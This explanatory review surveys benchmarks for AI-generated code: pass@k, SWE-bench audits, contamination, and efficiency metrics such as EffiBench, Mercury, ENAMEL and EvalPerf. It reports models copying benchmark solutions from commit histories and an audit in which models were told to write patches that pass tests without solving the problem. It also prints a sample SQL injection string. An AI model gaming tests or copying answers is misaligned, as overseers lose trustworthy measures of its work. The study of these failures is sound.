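# Benchmarking language models' code on correctness, execution efficiency and security together

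## What can be wrong with a program that passes its tests?

Researchers compare language models' programming ability using code benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic marking. Most benchmarks check only whether a program gives the right output on a small set of inputs. A program can pass and still be slow, open to attack or hard for other programmers to change.

Models now write a great deal of software. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). That figure covers Google alone, and nobody has measured the share across the industry, as EconoTimes notes in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers approve the code before the company uses it, but human approval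 may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet more often thought their code was safe. The study predates current models, but it is as relevant to the people who review code as to the models that write it.

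### How a code benchmark works

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern for many later benchmarks. Each task gives the model a Python function's name, its inputs and a short English description of what it should return, and the model writes the rest. Because a model can produce a different program on each attempt, researchers often sample several per task. A script then runs each program on a set of prepared inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each of these checks is a unit test. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct.

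Running generated code improved on the older method of comparing its text with that of a reference solution, a program known to be correct. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* that BLEU suits code badly because two programs can use completely different variable names and perform the same function. A program can also match the reference almost word for word and be wrong because it has a "less than" sign where the reference has "less than or equal to". Running the code handles both cases, provided that some test reaches the boundary where the two signs give different results.

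### Four programs for one task

Suppose a shop keeps customer records in a database, and the task is to write a function that takes a list of names and returns the records of customers with those names. A model writes four programs.

Program A sends the database one query with a blank for each name, and sends the names separately to fill the blanks. The database treats whatever fills a blank as plain text to look up.

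Program B also sends one query, but it builds the query as text, pasting each name between quotation marks. For Ana and Ben the query ends in `name IN ('Ana', 'Ben')`, which works. If a visitor to the shop's site types `x') OR ('1'='1` into the name box, the query ends in `name IN ('x') OR ('1'='1')`. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns the whole customer list. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the database query language. Depending on how the shop has set up its database, similar input can also alter or delete records.

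Program C fills in blanks as A does, so the attack fails against it, but C sends a separate query for every name. Nobody would notice the delay with two names, but if each trip to the database takes 2 milliseconds, a thousand names take two seconds. A makes only one trip.

Program D returns an empty list and never contacts the database at all.

The benchmark's unit test sets up a table with rows for Ana, Ben and Chloe, requests the first two and checks that two records come back. A, B and C pass, and D fails. A security check could send the visitor's malicious text in place of a name and look for records that should not have come back. B would fail this check, and A, C and D would pass. D would pass because it returns no records.

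| Program | Unit test with three rows | Injection attack | Waiting time for 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one query with blanks | passes | resists | 2 ms |
| B: names pasted into the query | passes | leaks every record | 2 ms |
| C: one query per name | passes | resists | 2,000 ms |
| D: returns nothing | fails | resists | 0 ms |

Programs A, B and C tie on the unit test alone, but D wins on security and speed combined. A ranks first only if all three measurements count and a program that fails the unit test gets no credit for the other two.

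Some benchmarks have that last rule built in. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public leaderboard of the same name that ranks models by the run time, peak memory and energy consumption of their programs. It measures a program only after the program has passed a correctness check, so it would never time D. It compares two programs only when they solve the same problem in the same language, because otherwise a model that wrote C++ would look faster than one that wrote Python. Twelve of the 13 models passed more than 90% of their attempts on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The slowest model's correct programs took on average 1.6 times as long to run as the fastest model's. On ten heavier computing tasks, the ratio was 3.6.

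The faults in the shop example went unnoticed partly because the test was weak. A customer named O'Brien would break program B without any attacker, because the apostrophe ends the quotation early and the database rejects the query. Adding that name to the test table would have made B fail on correctness. A test with a thousand names and a time limit would likewise have caught C. But somebody has to think of those tests, and the task description gave them no reason to, since it mentions neither attackers nor speed. There are also faults that no input will reveal. Program A could be eight clear lines, or it could be sixty, with variables called x1 and x2 and the same block of code pasted in three places. Its row in the table would be the same, but the longer version would be harder to change for a programmer who had to add a search by postcode next year.

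### The four criteria

Software engineers had terms for these differences long before language models wrote code. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 describes what makes a software product good. Its 2023 edition lists nine characteristics, and Kadam keeps the four that researchers can measure in source code, which are also the criteria that matter here.

Correctness means that the program does what the task describes, as far as tests can show. It is a narrower form of the standard's "functional suitability". Execution efficiency covers how long the program runs and how much memory it uses, usually compared with a reference solution for the same task. Rua and colleagues also include energy use. Security means the absence of weaknesses that an attacker could use. Readability and maintainability affect the people who will work on the code later, and they cover naming, structure, complexity,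 documentation and whether the code follows the conventions of its language. The standard also includes compatibility and reliability, but these are rarely measurable in a task that consists of one function, or even one project.

Of the four qualities, Kadam uses correctness as a control, reasoning that a technique which speeds up or hardens a program by breaking it has improved nothing. Program D is the extreme case. It is less clear how to weigh the other three against one another, and the standard does not specify this. In a survey of 109 studies that Kadam summarizes, Sun and colleagues found that researchers concentrate on security, efficiency and maintainability, while working programmers put maintainability and readability first.

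### Ways to check a program

Every criterion needs an oracle, something that decides whether a program meets it. The usual oracle for correctness is a set of unit tests, and for speed it is a timer. The oracle for readability is often a person or, increasingly, another language model. Security has two main kinds of oracle, which work very differently.

Static analyzers, such as the widely used CodeQL, Bandit and SonarQube, inspect source code for suspected faults without running it. For example, an analyzer can warn that a program assembles a database query from a function's own input. Nobody has to set up a database or think of an attack, and the analyzer also covers parts of the program that no test reaches. But because it relies on rules about what dangerous code tends to look like, it can flag a query assembled from strings that no outsider controls, and it can miss a weakness that fits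 none of its rules. The same tools count tangled or repetitive code, so they are also used to measure maintainability.

The other kind is the exploit test, which attacks the program and checks whether the attack succeeds. If the malicious name returns Chloe's record, that proves the program is vulnerable. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the program is secure, because a different attack might have worked. Exploit tests also take more effort, since someone must write an attack for each task and get the program running in a safe environment. Neither kind of oracle checks whether the program works, so an analyzer finds no fault in D.

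Analyzers and security researchers describe what they find using a shared catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type of software weakness a number. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. An entry describes a kind of mistake rather than a hole in a particular product, so the same number applies to program B and to any other program that makes B's mistake. Benchmark makers often select a set of CWEs and write one or more tasks for each. Fu and colleagues, in a study that Kadam cites, looked at code from Copilot and two other AI assistants in public projects and found weaknesses in 43 CWE categories. The selection matters because a model can get a perfect score on a benchmark that covers ten of these categories without being tested on the other 33.

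Kadam warns that figures from studies with different oracles cannot be compared, even when they appear to describe the same property. One study counts analyzer warnings, another counts successful attacks and a third reports ratios of run times.

### Single functions and whole projects

The size of the task also matters. In a function-level task, such as the shop example or anything in HumanEval, the model writes one self-contained function. In a repository-level task, it must change an existing project with many files (a repository is the folder that holds a project and its history). The best-known repository-level benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from problems that users reported in real open-source projects and uses tests to check whether the model's change fixed the problem. Models usually work on these tasks as coding agents, which run in a loop with tools that let them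 read files, execute code and revise what they wrote.

A program can be wrong in more ways when it is part of a larger project. The shop's software may already contain a function for looking up customers, in which case a second one is clutter that developers must keep consistent with the first. The software may also have a rule that staff see only the customers of their own branch, which Program A would break even though it has no faults in isolation. Other faults appear only over time, so a task that ends after one function cannot reveal them. SlopCodeBench has agents repeatedly extend their own earlier solutions, and Kadam reports that in most runs the code grows wordier and its structure deteriorates.

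The best models have little room left to improve their correctness scores on either small or large tasks. Scores on HumanEval, which has small tasks, saturated first, and by September 1, 2026 the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, which has larger ones. When nearly every model passes, the tests can no longer show which one writes better code, so measuring efficiency and security has become more pressing.

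### How the measurements grew apart

Benchmarks for these criteria developed separately. In 2021, HumanEval measured correctness, while Pearce and colleagues tested the security of code from GitHub Copilot, an assistant released that year that completes code as a programmer types. They used scenarios built around high-risk CWEs and found about 40% of the programs vulnerable. The two projects used different tasks and oracles, so neither could show whether the programs that worked were also secure.

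Benchmarks devoted to efficiency, such as EffiBench and Mercury, arrived in 2024. A survey by Chen and colleagues in August of that year listed both as established frameworks for measuring run-time performance, but still listed security among the challenges ahead. Benchmarks that test the same programs for both correctness and security, such as CWEval and BaxBench, became common only from 2025. BaxBench has models write the server side of web applications, checks whether each application works, and attacks it to test its security.

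The criteria are tested separately partly because a task that suits one may be useless for another. A function that checks whether a word is a palindrome is a good test of correctness, but it runs too quickly for a timer to distinguish an efficient version from an inefficient one. Of the 1,973 LeetCode problems that Rua and colleagues started with, only 886 had run times long and varied enough to meet their requirements for reliable measurement. Security also rules out some tasks, including the palindrome function, which gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

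Researchers still tend to measure one quality at a time, as these early benchmarks did. Kadam collected 628 studies, from July 2021 to October 2026, of techniques meant to make generated code more readable, faster or safer. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve.

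## How much does a test-pass score tell us?

Benchmarks that measure speed or security usually begin by discarding every program that fails its unit tests, so a wrong pass or fail also affects the speed or security results. Passing depends partly on the program's quality, but also on who wrote the tests and whether the task was in the model's training data.

### Calculating pass@k

Researchers could estimate pass@k by letting a model try a task k times and seeing whether any program passes, but that gives only a yes or a no. The paper that introduced HumanEval has a better method. Researchers sample n programs for the task, where n is at least k, and count the c programs that pass every test. Then

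pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all tasks.

Pass@k is one minus the share of possible groups of k programs in which no program passes. Suppose a model writes ten programs and three pass. Seven of the ten fail, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 of them include only failures. That share is about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92.

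The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which treats c/n as the model's chance of success, underestimates pass@5 on average. It gives 0.83 here, which would be right if the model's chance of success were exactly 0.3. But 0.3 is an estimate from ten programs, and the errors in it do not cancel out. If one fewer program had passed by chance, the simpler formula would give 0.67, a drop of 0.16. If one more had passed, it would give 0.92, a rise of only 0.09. For a model whose true chance is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.83, but the simpler formula averages about 0.76 over many sets of ten programs. The first formula averages exactly the true value, though any single result from it can still be some way off, as 0.92 would be for this model.

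Averaging over tasks also hides how consistently a model solves each one. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.50, and so does a model that solves every task half the time. With three attempts, the first model still solves half the tasks, while the second solves 88% of them at least once (pass@3) and only 13% all three times (pass^3). Snorkel AI (2026) publishes pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 for its benchmark Senior SWE-Bench. Pass@3 suits a user who can recognize the right program among three, while pass^3 is more relevant to someone who lets an agent change code unattended.

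### Scoring changes to a whole project

Each task in SWE-bench and its successors starts from a problem report that a project's developers have already dealt with, and the tests come from their fix. OpenAI distinguishes FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the fix, from PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass both before and after and catch changes that break something else. The model is given the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its edits, called a patch, resolve the task only if every test in both sets passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that the model resolves, which is the same as pass@1 with n = 1 when a leaderboard allows one attempt per task. It doesn't measure whether the project's maintainers would accept the patches.

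A resolve rate describes a model together with its harness, the software that gives it the task and tools. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 resolves 82.6% of tasks with Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line. It resolves 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex and 76.2% with Factory. This difference of about six points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on the list, so comparing models' resolve rates means little unless they use the same harness.

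### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per task on average. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which used ChatGPT to write extra inputs and then altered those inputs automatically to make many more. They ran a reference solution on each input to get the expected output. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests. The largest drop in pass rate ranged from 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed per task. Two open models built on Meta's CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the original tests but above it on the new ones.

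One of the programs that EvalPlus caught was written by ChatGPT to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them, but then converted the result into a set, a Python type that does not keep order, and back into a list. The numbers happened to come out sorted with HumanEval's inputs, but when both lists contained 6, 8 and 1, the program returned 8, 1, 6.

Tests for whole projects have gaps too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the problem, and ran every passing patch beside the reference solution to see whether the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests without solving the problem on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, did so on 28 or 29 of them in each of three runs. The number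 of gaps an audit finds therefore depends on which model writes the patches.

These rates probably overestimate how often tests are bad, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable solution. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the problem report describes, the figure for Sonnet 5.5 fell from 58% of tasks to 22%. The attacking models had also seen part of the reference solution and were told to get wrong patches past the tests, an instruction that models don't get in a benchmark.

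### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to try to fix bad tests in SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had slowly risen to only 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks (27.6%), which OpenAI picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 tasks had no faults,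 the overall share would be about 16%.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never mentioned. For one task in SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers' original change fixed three problems, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

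This happens because the developers wrote their tests to check a particular fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

### Answers the model has already seen

By September 1, 2026, sixteen models on Vals AI's leaderboard had scored above 83.6%, the highest score possible if those 82 tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 97%, solving 485 of the 500 tasks. Assuming the tests had not changed, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty.

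Some of those may have been guessable. A model that reads the rest of Pylint's code might well infer `get_annotation`. But models may also have memorized the answer, because SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects whose code and release notes are common training material. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, in the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning identified roughly which version of Django had added that parameter.

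OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the changed lines and their line numbers when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The post gives examples but no overall rate, so readers cannot subtract the effect of memory from a score. The probe also predates the models that led the list in September.

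Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix will use the function names that the tests require, while a model that works out its own solution may not. The second model then scores lower because its training data did not include the fix.

Even without contamination, the best scores are too close together to rank the models. The top seven are within two points (ten tasks) of one another, and about 80 tasks have suspect tests. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

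### SWE-Bench Pro and its audits

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. To limit contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences and other tasks from the private code of start-ups. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, which may make model developers wary of training on such code. At launch, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks.

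The top score reached 80.3% within eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A team of AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 (27% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 (34%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither method covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults in them are missing from the totals.

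Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. But the reviewers also found tests that passed incomplete work. The engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reports 8% false positives (wrong work that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct work that failed) in its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

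Private code and careful licensing do not help if a model can look up the answer during the test. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, describes similar leaks in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks the company used. Poolside patched the leaks before running its own tests.

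A repaired edition, SWE-Bench Pro V2, came out in October 2026. Rajan reports that its makers spent 404 engineer-hours on it and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack a sample of 100 tasks from the new edition and found 23 that still accepted a wrong patch. Rajan made only one attempt per setting and could not determine whether the passing patches were right for another 35 tasks, so the true number may be higher.

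### Newer tasks and hand-written tests

One way to avoid contamination is to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench, which appeared in 2024, collects programming contest problems and records when each was published, so researchers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both did worse on LeetCode problems published after their training data ended. The method works only if new problems keep being added, and LiveCodeBench's latest release stops at April 2025, so it has nothing new for models trained since then.

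LiveCodeBench Pro applies the same idea to much harder problems, taken from the Codeforces website and the main international contests for students. It also avoided saturation, at least for a while. At its launch in June 2025, the best model, without access to tools, solved 53% of the medium problems on the first try and none of the hard ones. Those scores are now out of date, and the last public set of problems covers July to September 2025. Testing a current model fairly would require repeating the procedure with contests held after the model's training ended.

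DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its authors wrote each task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix for a model to have memorized. Agents work without internet access. Instead of relying on the developers' old tests, each task has a hand-written verifier that checks what the program does, regardless of function names. Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. Writing the tasks and verifiers by hand limits their number, and with 113 tasks, each one is worth almost a percentage point per run. Each model attempts the whole set four times, which reduces the noise from its varying answers but not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

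The evidence conflicts on how reliable DeepSWE's verifiers are. The benchmark's makers report that an independent judge disputed 1.4% of their verdicts, compared with 32.4% for SWE-Bench Pro. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the best models and classed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. But TestJack, another audit from 2026, wrote new tests for patches that had passed and refuted 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it checked.

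Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a wrong patch. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions mention, which is close to TestJack's 43.5%. Rajan then had two models screen those patches. Both called 47 wrong, but a stricter review, also by a model, confirmed only 12 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and found 15 unclear. No person checked any of them. TestJack used different models and runs, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound by design, because a patch had to fail at every stage to count. The real share could be several times as large and still be far below 43.5%. Engineers would need to read a sample of the disputed patches to find out.

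### Passing the errors on

A conditional score for speed or security covers only the programs that passed the functional tests, so it includes any incorrect programs those tests missed. In the shop example from the previous section, suppose the only unit test looks up a customer who is not in the table, for which the correct answer is an empty list. Program D, which always returns an empty list, passes, and it is both the fastest of the four programs and impossible to attack.

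The effect is harder to spot in a larger set of programs. Suppose 100 of a model's programs pass, of which 90 run exactly as fast as the reference solution and 10 skip part of the work and finish in a tenth of the time. The average run time is 91% of the reference, so the model appears 9% faster because of its mistakes. Stricter unit tests would remove those 10 programs and the apparent speed advantage. Correct-and-secure rates apply the pass@k formula to programs that pass both functional and security tests. They have the same weakness, because code that leaves out a risky step is hard to exploit.

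Tests that reject correct programs distort the comparison differently, because the programs that pass tend to look like the reference solution and so probably resemble it in speed and security. A faster program with a different design might be rejected before its speed is measured. Contamination has a similar effect, since a model that reproduces a memorized reference solution also reproduces its speed. EffiBench and Mercury, two of the main efficiency benchmarks, take their tasks from LeetCode, where users publish their solutions and discuss how to speed them up.

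Saturated pass rates do less harm when researchers compare speed. If nearly every program passes, they can compare the speed of different models' programs on almost the same set of tasks, as they could in PerfArena. When pass rates are lower, models fail different tasks, and a weak model may be timed mainly on easy ones unless researchers restrict the comparison to tasks that every model solved.

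## How is the speed and memory use of generated code measured, and can the scores be trusted?

A run time means little by itself, because the same program takes longer on an older computer and half a second may be quick for one task and slow for another. Efficiency benchmarks therefore compare each program with others for the same task on the same machine. Four benchmarks from 2024 (EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf) make this comparison in different ways. Each fixes a flaw in a simpler method but has flaws of its own.

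### EffiBench: time relative to a reference solution

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, collected 1,000 LeetCode problems that call for standard techniques such as sorting and binary search. For each one they took a top-starred answer from the site's discussion forum as the reference solution. They discard programs that fail a test, and for the N correct programs that remain they calculate

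normalized execution time = (1/N) × Σ (t / r)

where t is a program's run time and r is the reference solution's run time on the same task. A score of 2 means that the model's programs take twice as long as the references on average.

EffiBench applies the same formula to peak memory, the most a program holds at any moment, and to total memory, the area under a graph of memory use against time. A program that holds 100 megabytes for three seconds has the same total as one that holds 300 megabytes for one second. GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the references and used 1.92 times the peak memory and 6.36 times the total memory. The total memory figure is close to the product of the other two, so it adds little information.

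EffiBench averages each model's scores over only the problems that model solved, which can favor weak models. StarCoder2-15B had the best time score of all 42 models, 2.59, but it solved only 0.7% of the problems, or about seven. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared seven commercial models on the 210 problems that all seven had solved. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst score of the seven, 3.40, when each model was scored on all the problems it had solved. On the shared problems it came third, with 3.07 to GPT-4's 3.06.

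A ratio also has no upper limit, so a few very slow programs can raise the average. One program from that same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo took 69 times as long as its reference and alone added about 0.13 to the model's average of 3.40. Averaging ratios can even make the slower of two models appear faster. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model A whose programs are half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. A's average speedup over B is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100, or about 1.5, although A is slower on 99 of the 100 tasks.

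### Mercury: a position between the fastest and slowest human

Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, limited how much any one program can count. Their benchmark has 256 LeetCode tasks, each with a set of past human submissions, 18.4 on average. They run all of these to find the fastest time F and the slowest time S. A program that takes time t then gets

Beyond = (S − t) / (S − F)

If t is below F or above S, they replace it with F or S, so the result lies between 0 and 1. A program that fails a test gets 0. The model's score is the average over all its programs, including failures, so every model's average covers the same tasks.

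Including failures makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that solves 60% of the tasks at top speed can get the same 0.6 as a model that solves every task at a moderate speed. Du and colleagues therefore report the ordinary pass rate beside Beyond. In 2024 the leading models passed about 65% of tasks but scored under 50% on Beyond, and the difference is due to slow solutions.

Du and colleagues call Beyond a percentile, but it measures where a program's runtime falls between the fastest and slowest human solutions, not the share of human solutions it beats. Suppose five people's solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 milliseconds. A program that takes 200 milliseconds gets (1,000 − 200) / (1,000 − 100), or 0.89, even though four of the five people wrote something faster. Without the slowest solution, the same program would get 0. Mercury accepts tasks with as few as two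 human solutions, so one unusually slow solution may distort the scale for some tasks. Developers still use the metric. For example, the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (March 2026) relies on Mercury to assess its model's efficiency.

### ENAMEL: expert solutions and a time limit

A human solution from a website may be slow. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, had an expert write the fastest solution they could for 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems, leaving out those too trivial to time. The expert also designed inputs of increasing size. For a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, the smallest inputs (n up to 10) only check correctness. A naive program that keeps recalculating the same values can't finish the next group, with n up to 30, in time. Inputs up to 9,000 and 10,000 distinguish the ordinary method of adding up the sequence term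 by term from two much faster mathematical shortcuts.

Large inputs force a benchmark to set a time limit, because some programs would otherwise run for hours. When the limit expires, nobody knows how long the program would have taken. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. If a benchmark records the limit as the run time, an infinite loop appears to take ten seconds, and if it drops the program, the model's average improves because of its worst answer. ENAMEL avoids both with a score that reaches zero exactly at the limit. For each level of input size,

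level score = (T − t) / (T − r), or 0 if t is T or more

where T is the time limit, t is the program's slowest run at that level and r is the expert solution's slowest run. With a limit of 2 seconds and an expert time of 1 second, a program that takes 1.5 seconds gets 0.5. One that would take 2.1 seconds and one that would never stop both get 0. The program's efficiency score e is a weighted average over the levels, or 0 if the program is wrong.

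The benchmark then extends pass@k to these scores. Eff@k is the expected score of the best of k programs. To estimate it from n sampled programs, Qiu and colleagues sort the scores from lowest, e(1), to highest, e(n), and calculate

eff@k = Σ [C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × e(r), for r from k to n

where r is now a position in the sorted list. The fraction is the share of all groups of k programs in which the r-th program is the best. Suppose four programs score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the program with 0.2 is the best in one, the program with 0.5 in two and the program with 0.9 in three, so eff@2 is (0.2 + 1.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 0.65. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives pass@k.

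HumanEval's own reference solutions got an eff@1 of only 0.455 on this scale, and 34 of them ran out of time. GPT-4, the strongest commercial model at the time, got 0.454 while solving 83% of the problems. These scores depend on the time limit T, which ENAMEL sets as a multiple of the expert's time. A program that takes 1.5 times as long as the expert's gets 0.5 if the multiple is 2 and 0.875 if it is 5. An eff@1 of 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that the code runs at 45% of the expert's speed.

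### EvalPerf: ranking among many solutions

Liu and colleagues, the group behind EvalPlus, wanted a score that doesn't depend on a time limit or on the most extreme human solution. Their benchmark, EvalPerf, takes 121 tasks from HumanEval+ and a similar set of beginners' Python problems. Large inputs don't always make a program do much work. If a function checks whether a number is prime, a large random number is a poor test, because half of all numbers are even and any sensible program rejects those at once. A large prime is a better one. Liu and colleagues had a language model write a small generator for each task that produces difficult inputs of any requested size. They then doubled the size until some correct program needed more than 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory.

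For comparison they collected correct programs from 21 open models and sorted them from slowest to fastest. Wherever the cost drops sharply from one program to the next, by at least 20%, they start a new cluster. The slowest program in each cluster serves as its marker. A new program gets

differential performance score = the largest rᵢ for which the program beats marker i, or 0 if it beats none

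where rᵢ is the share of collected programs in cluster i and all slower clusters. Suppose 40 of 100 programs fall in the slowest cluster, then 30, 20 and 10 in faster ones. A new program that beats the third marker but not the fourth gets 90%. A program 100 times faster than the fourth marker gets 100%, and so does one that beats it by a hair. This keeps freak results from dominating the average, but it also sets a ceiling. The collected programs came from open models of 2024, and a current model could reach the top cluster on most tasks while much faster solutions exist.

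The basic score averages only over tasks a model solved, so models can be scored on different tasks, as in EffiBench. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) describes the stricter default procedure. Each model writes 100 programs per task, and a task counts for a model only if at least ten of its programs are correct. The ranking comes from comparing every pair of models on the tasks that count for both.

### Clock time and instruction counts

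In EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues also replaced clock time with the number of machine instructions the processor executes, which modern processors count in hardware. Clock time depends on what else the computer is doing, how the operating system shares out the processor, and whether the data is in the processor's fast cache memory. None of these changes which instructions a program needs for a given input, so the count hardly varies between runs.

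Clock time can vary a lot. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode's own timing system five times, and the largest reading was typically 1.26 times the smallest and, in the worst case, 8.5 times. They also cite PIE, an earlier benchmark that timed identical programs against each other on real hardware and measured an average speedup of 1.12 where there was none. PIE then switched to a simulated processor. COFFE, a later benchmark, counts instructions as EvalPerf does and uses stress tests written by a language model. EffiBench-X extends EffiBench from Python to six languages.

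An instruction count only approximates speed. Program C in the shop example spends nearly all of its two seconds waiting for the database, and waiting takes few instructions. A program that splits its work between two processor cores may execute more instructions and still finish sooner. The count also leaves out memory use. Clock time is steady enough to use when a program is run repeatedly on a machine doing little else. PerfArena measured time this way, and repeated runs of one program typically varied by 1.3% on short problems and 2.8% on heavier ones.

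### A re-test of four benchmarks

Small inputs are a bigger problem than noise. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (July 2026), Le, Xu and colleagues re-tested 1,538 tasks from all four benchmarks. Each task came with a standard solution and a second one that should be faster. If a benchmark can't detect the difference between the two, it is unlikely to detect a model's improvements. They ran both solutions 30 times on the supplied tests and used a statistical test to check whether the second was faster by more than chance would explain.

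Only 94 of the supposedly fast solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster than the standard ones. Researchers then read the code for 308 of the other 1,444 tasks. In 99 of them, the "fast" solution was no real improvement. Eighty only renamed variables or rearranged the code, four swapped in an equivalent built-in function, and 15 were identical to the standard solution. The other 209 used a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small for it to matter. One EffiBench task is to find the longest stretch of a text without repeated characters, and the longest text in its tests had ten characters.

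To get harder inputs, Le and colleagues had a language model write ten tests per task, then diagnose and repair the ones that failed. They ran these tests on the 1,345 tasks where a real improvement was still possible. With tests written by GPT-4o, another 342 fast solutions (25.43% of the tasks) were significantly faster, and with tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1, 323 were. COFFE's test generator found at most 27. The new tests still missed the improvement in about half of the 209 tasks where people had confirmed a better method. In some cases the model had tested a helper function that the faster solution no longer contained.

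| Benchmark | Tasks re-tested | Runs per program in the original benchmark | Fast solution significantly faster, supplied tests | Same, adding GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 6 | 6.7% | 56.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 13.6% | 45.8% |
| All | 1,538 | | 6.1% | 28.3% |

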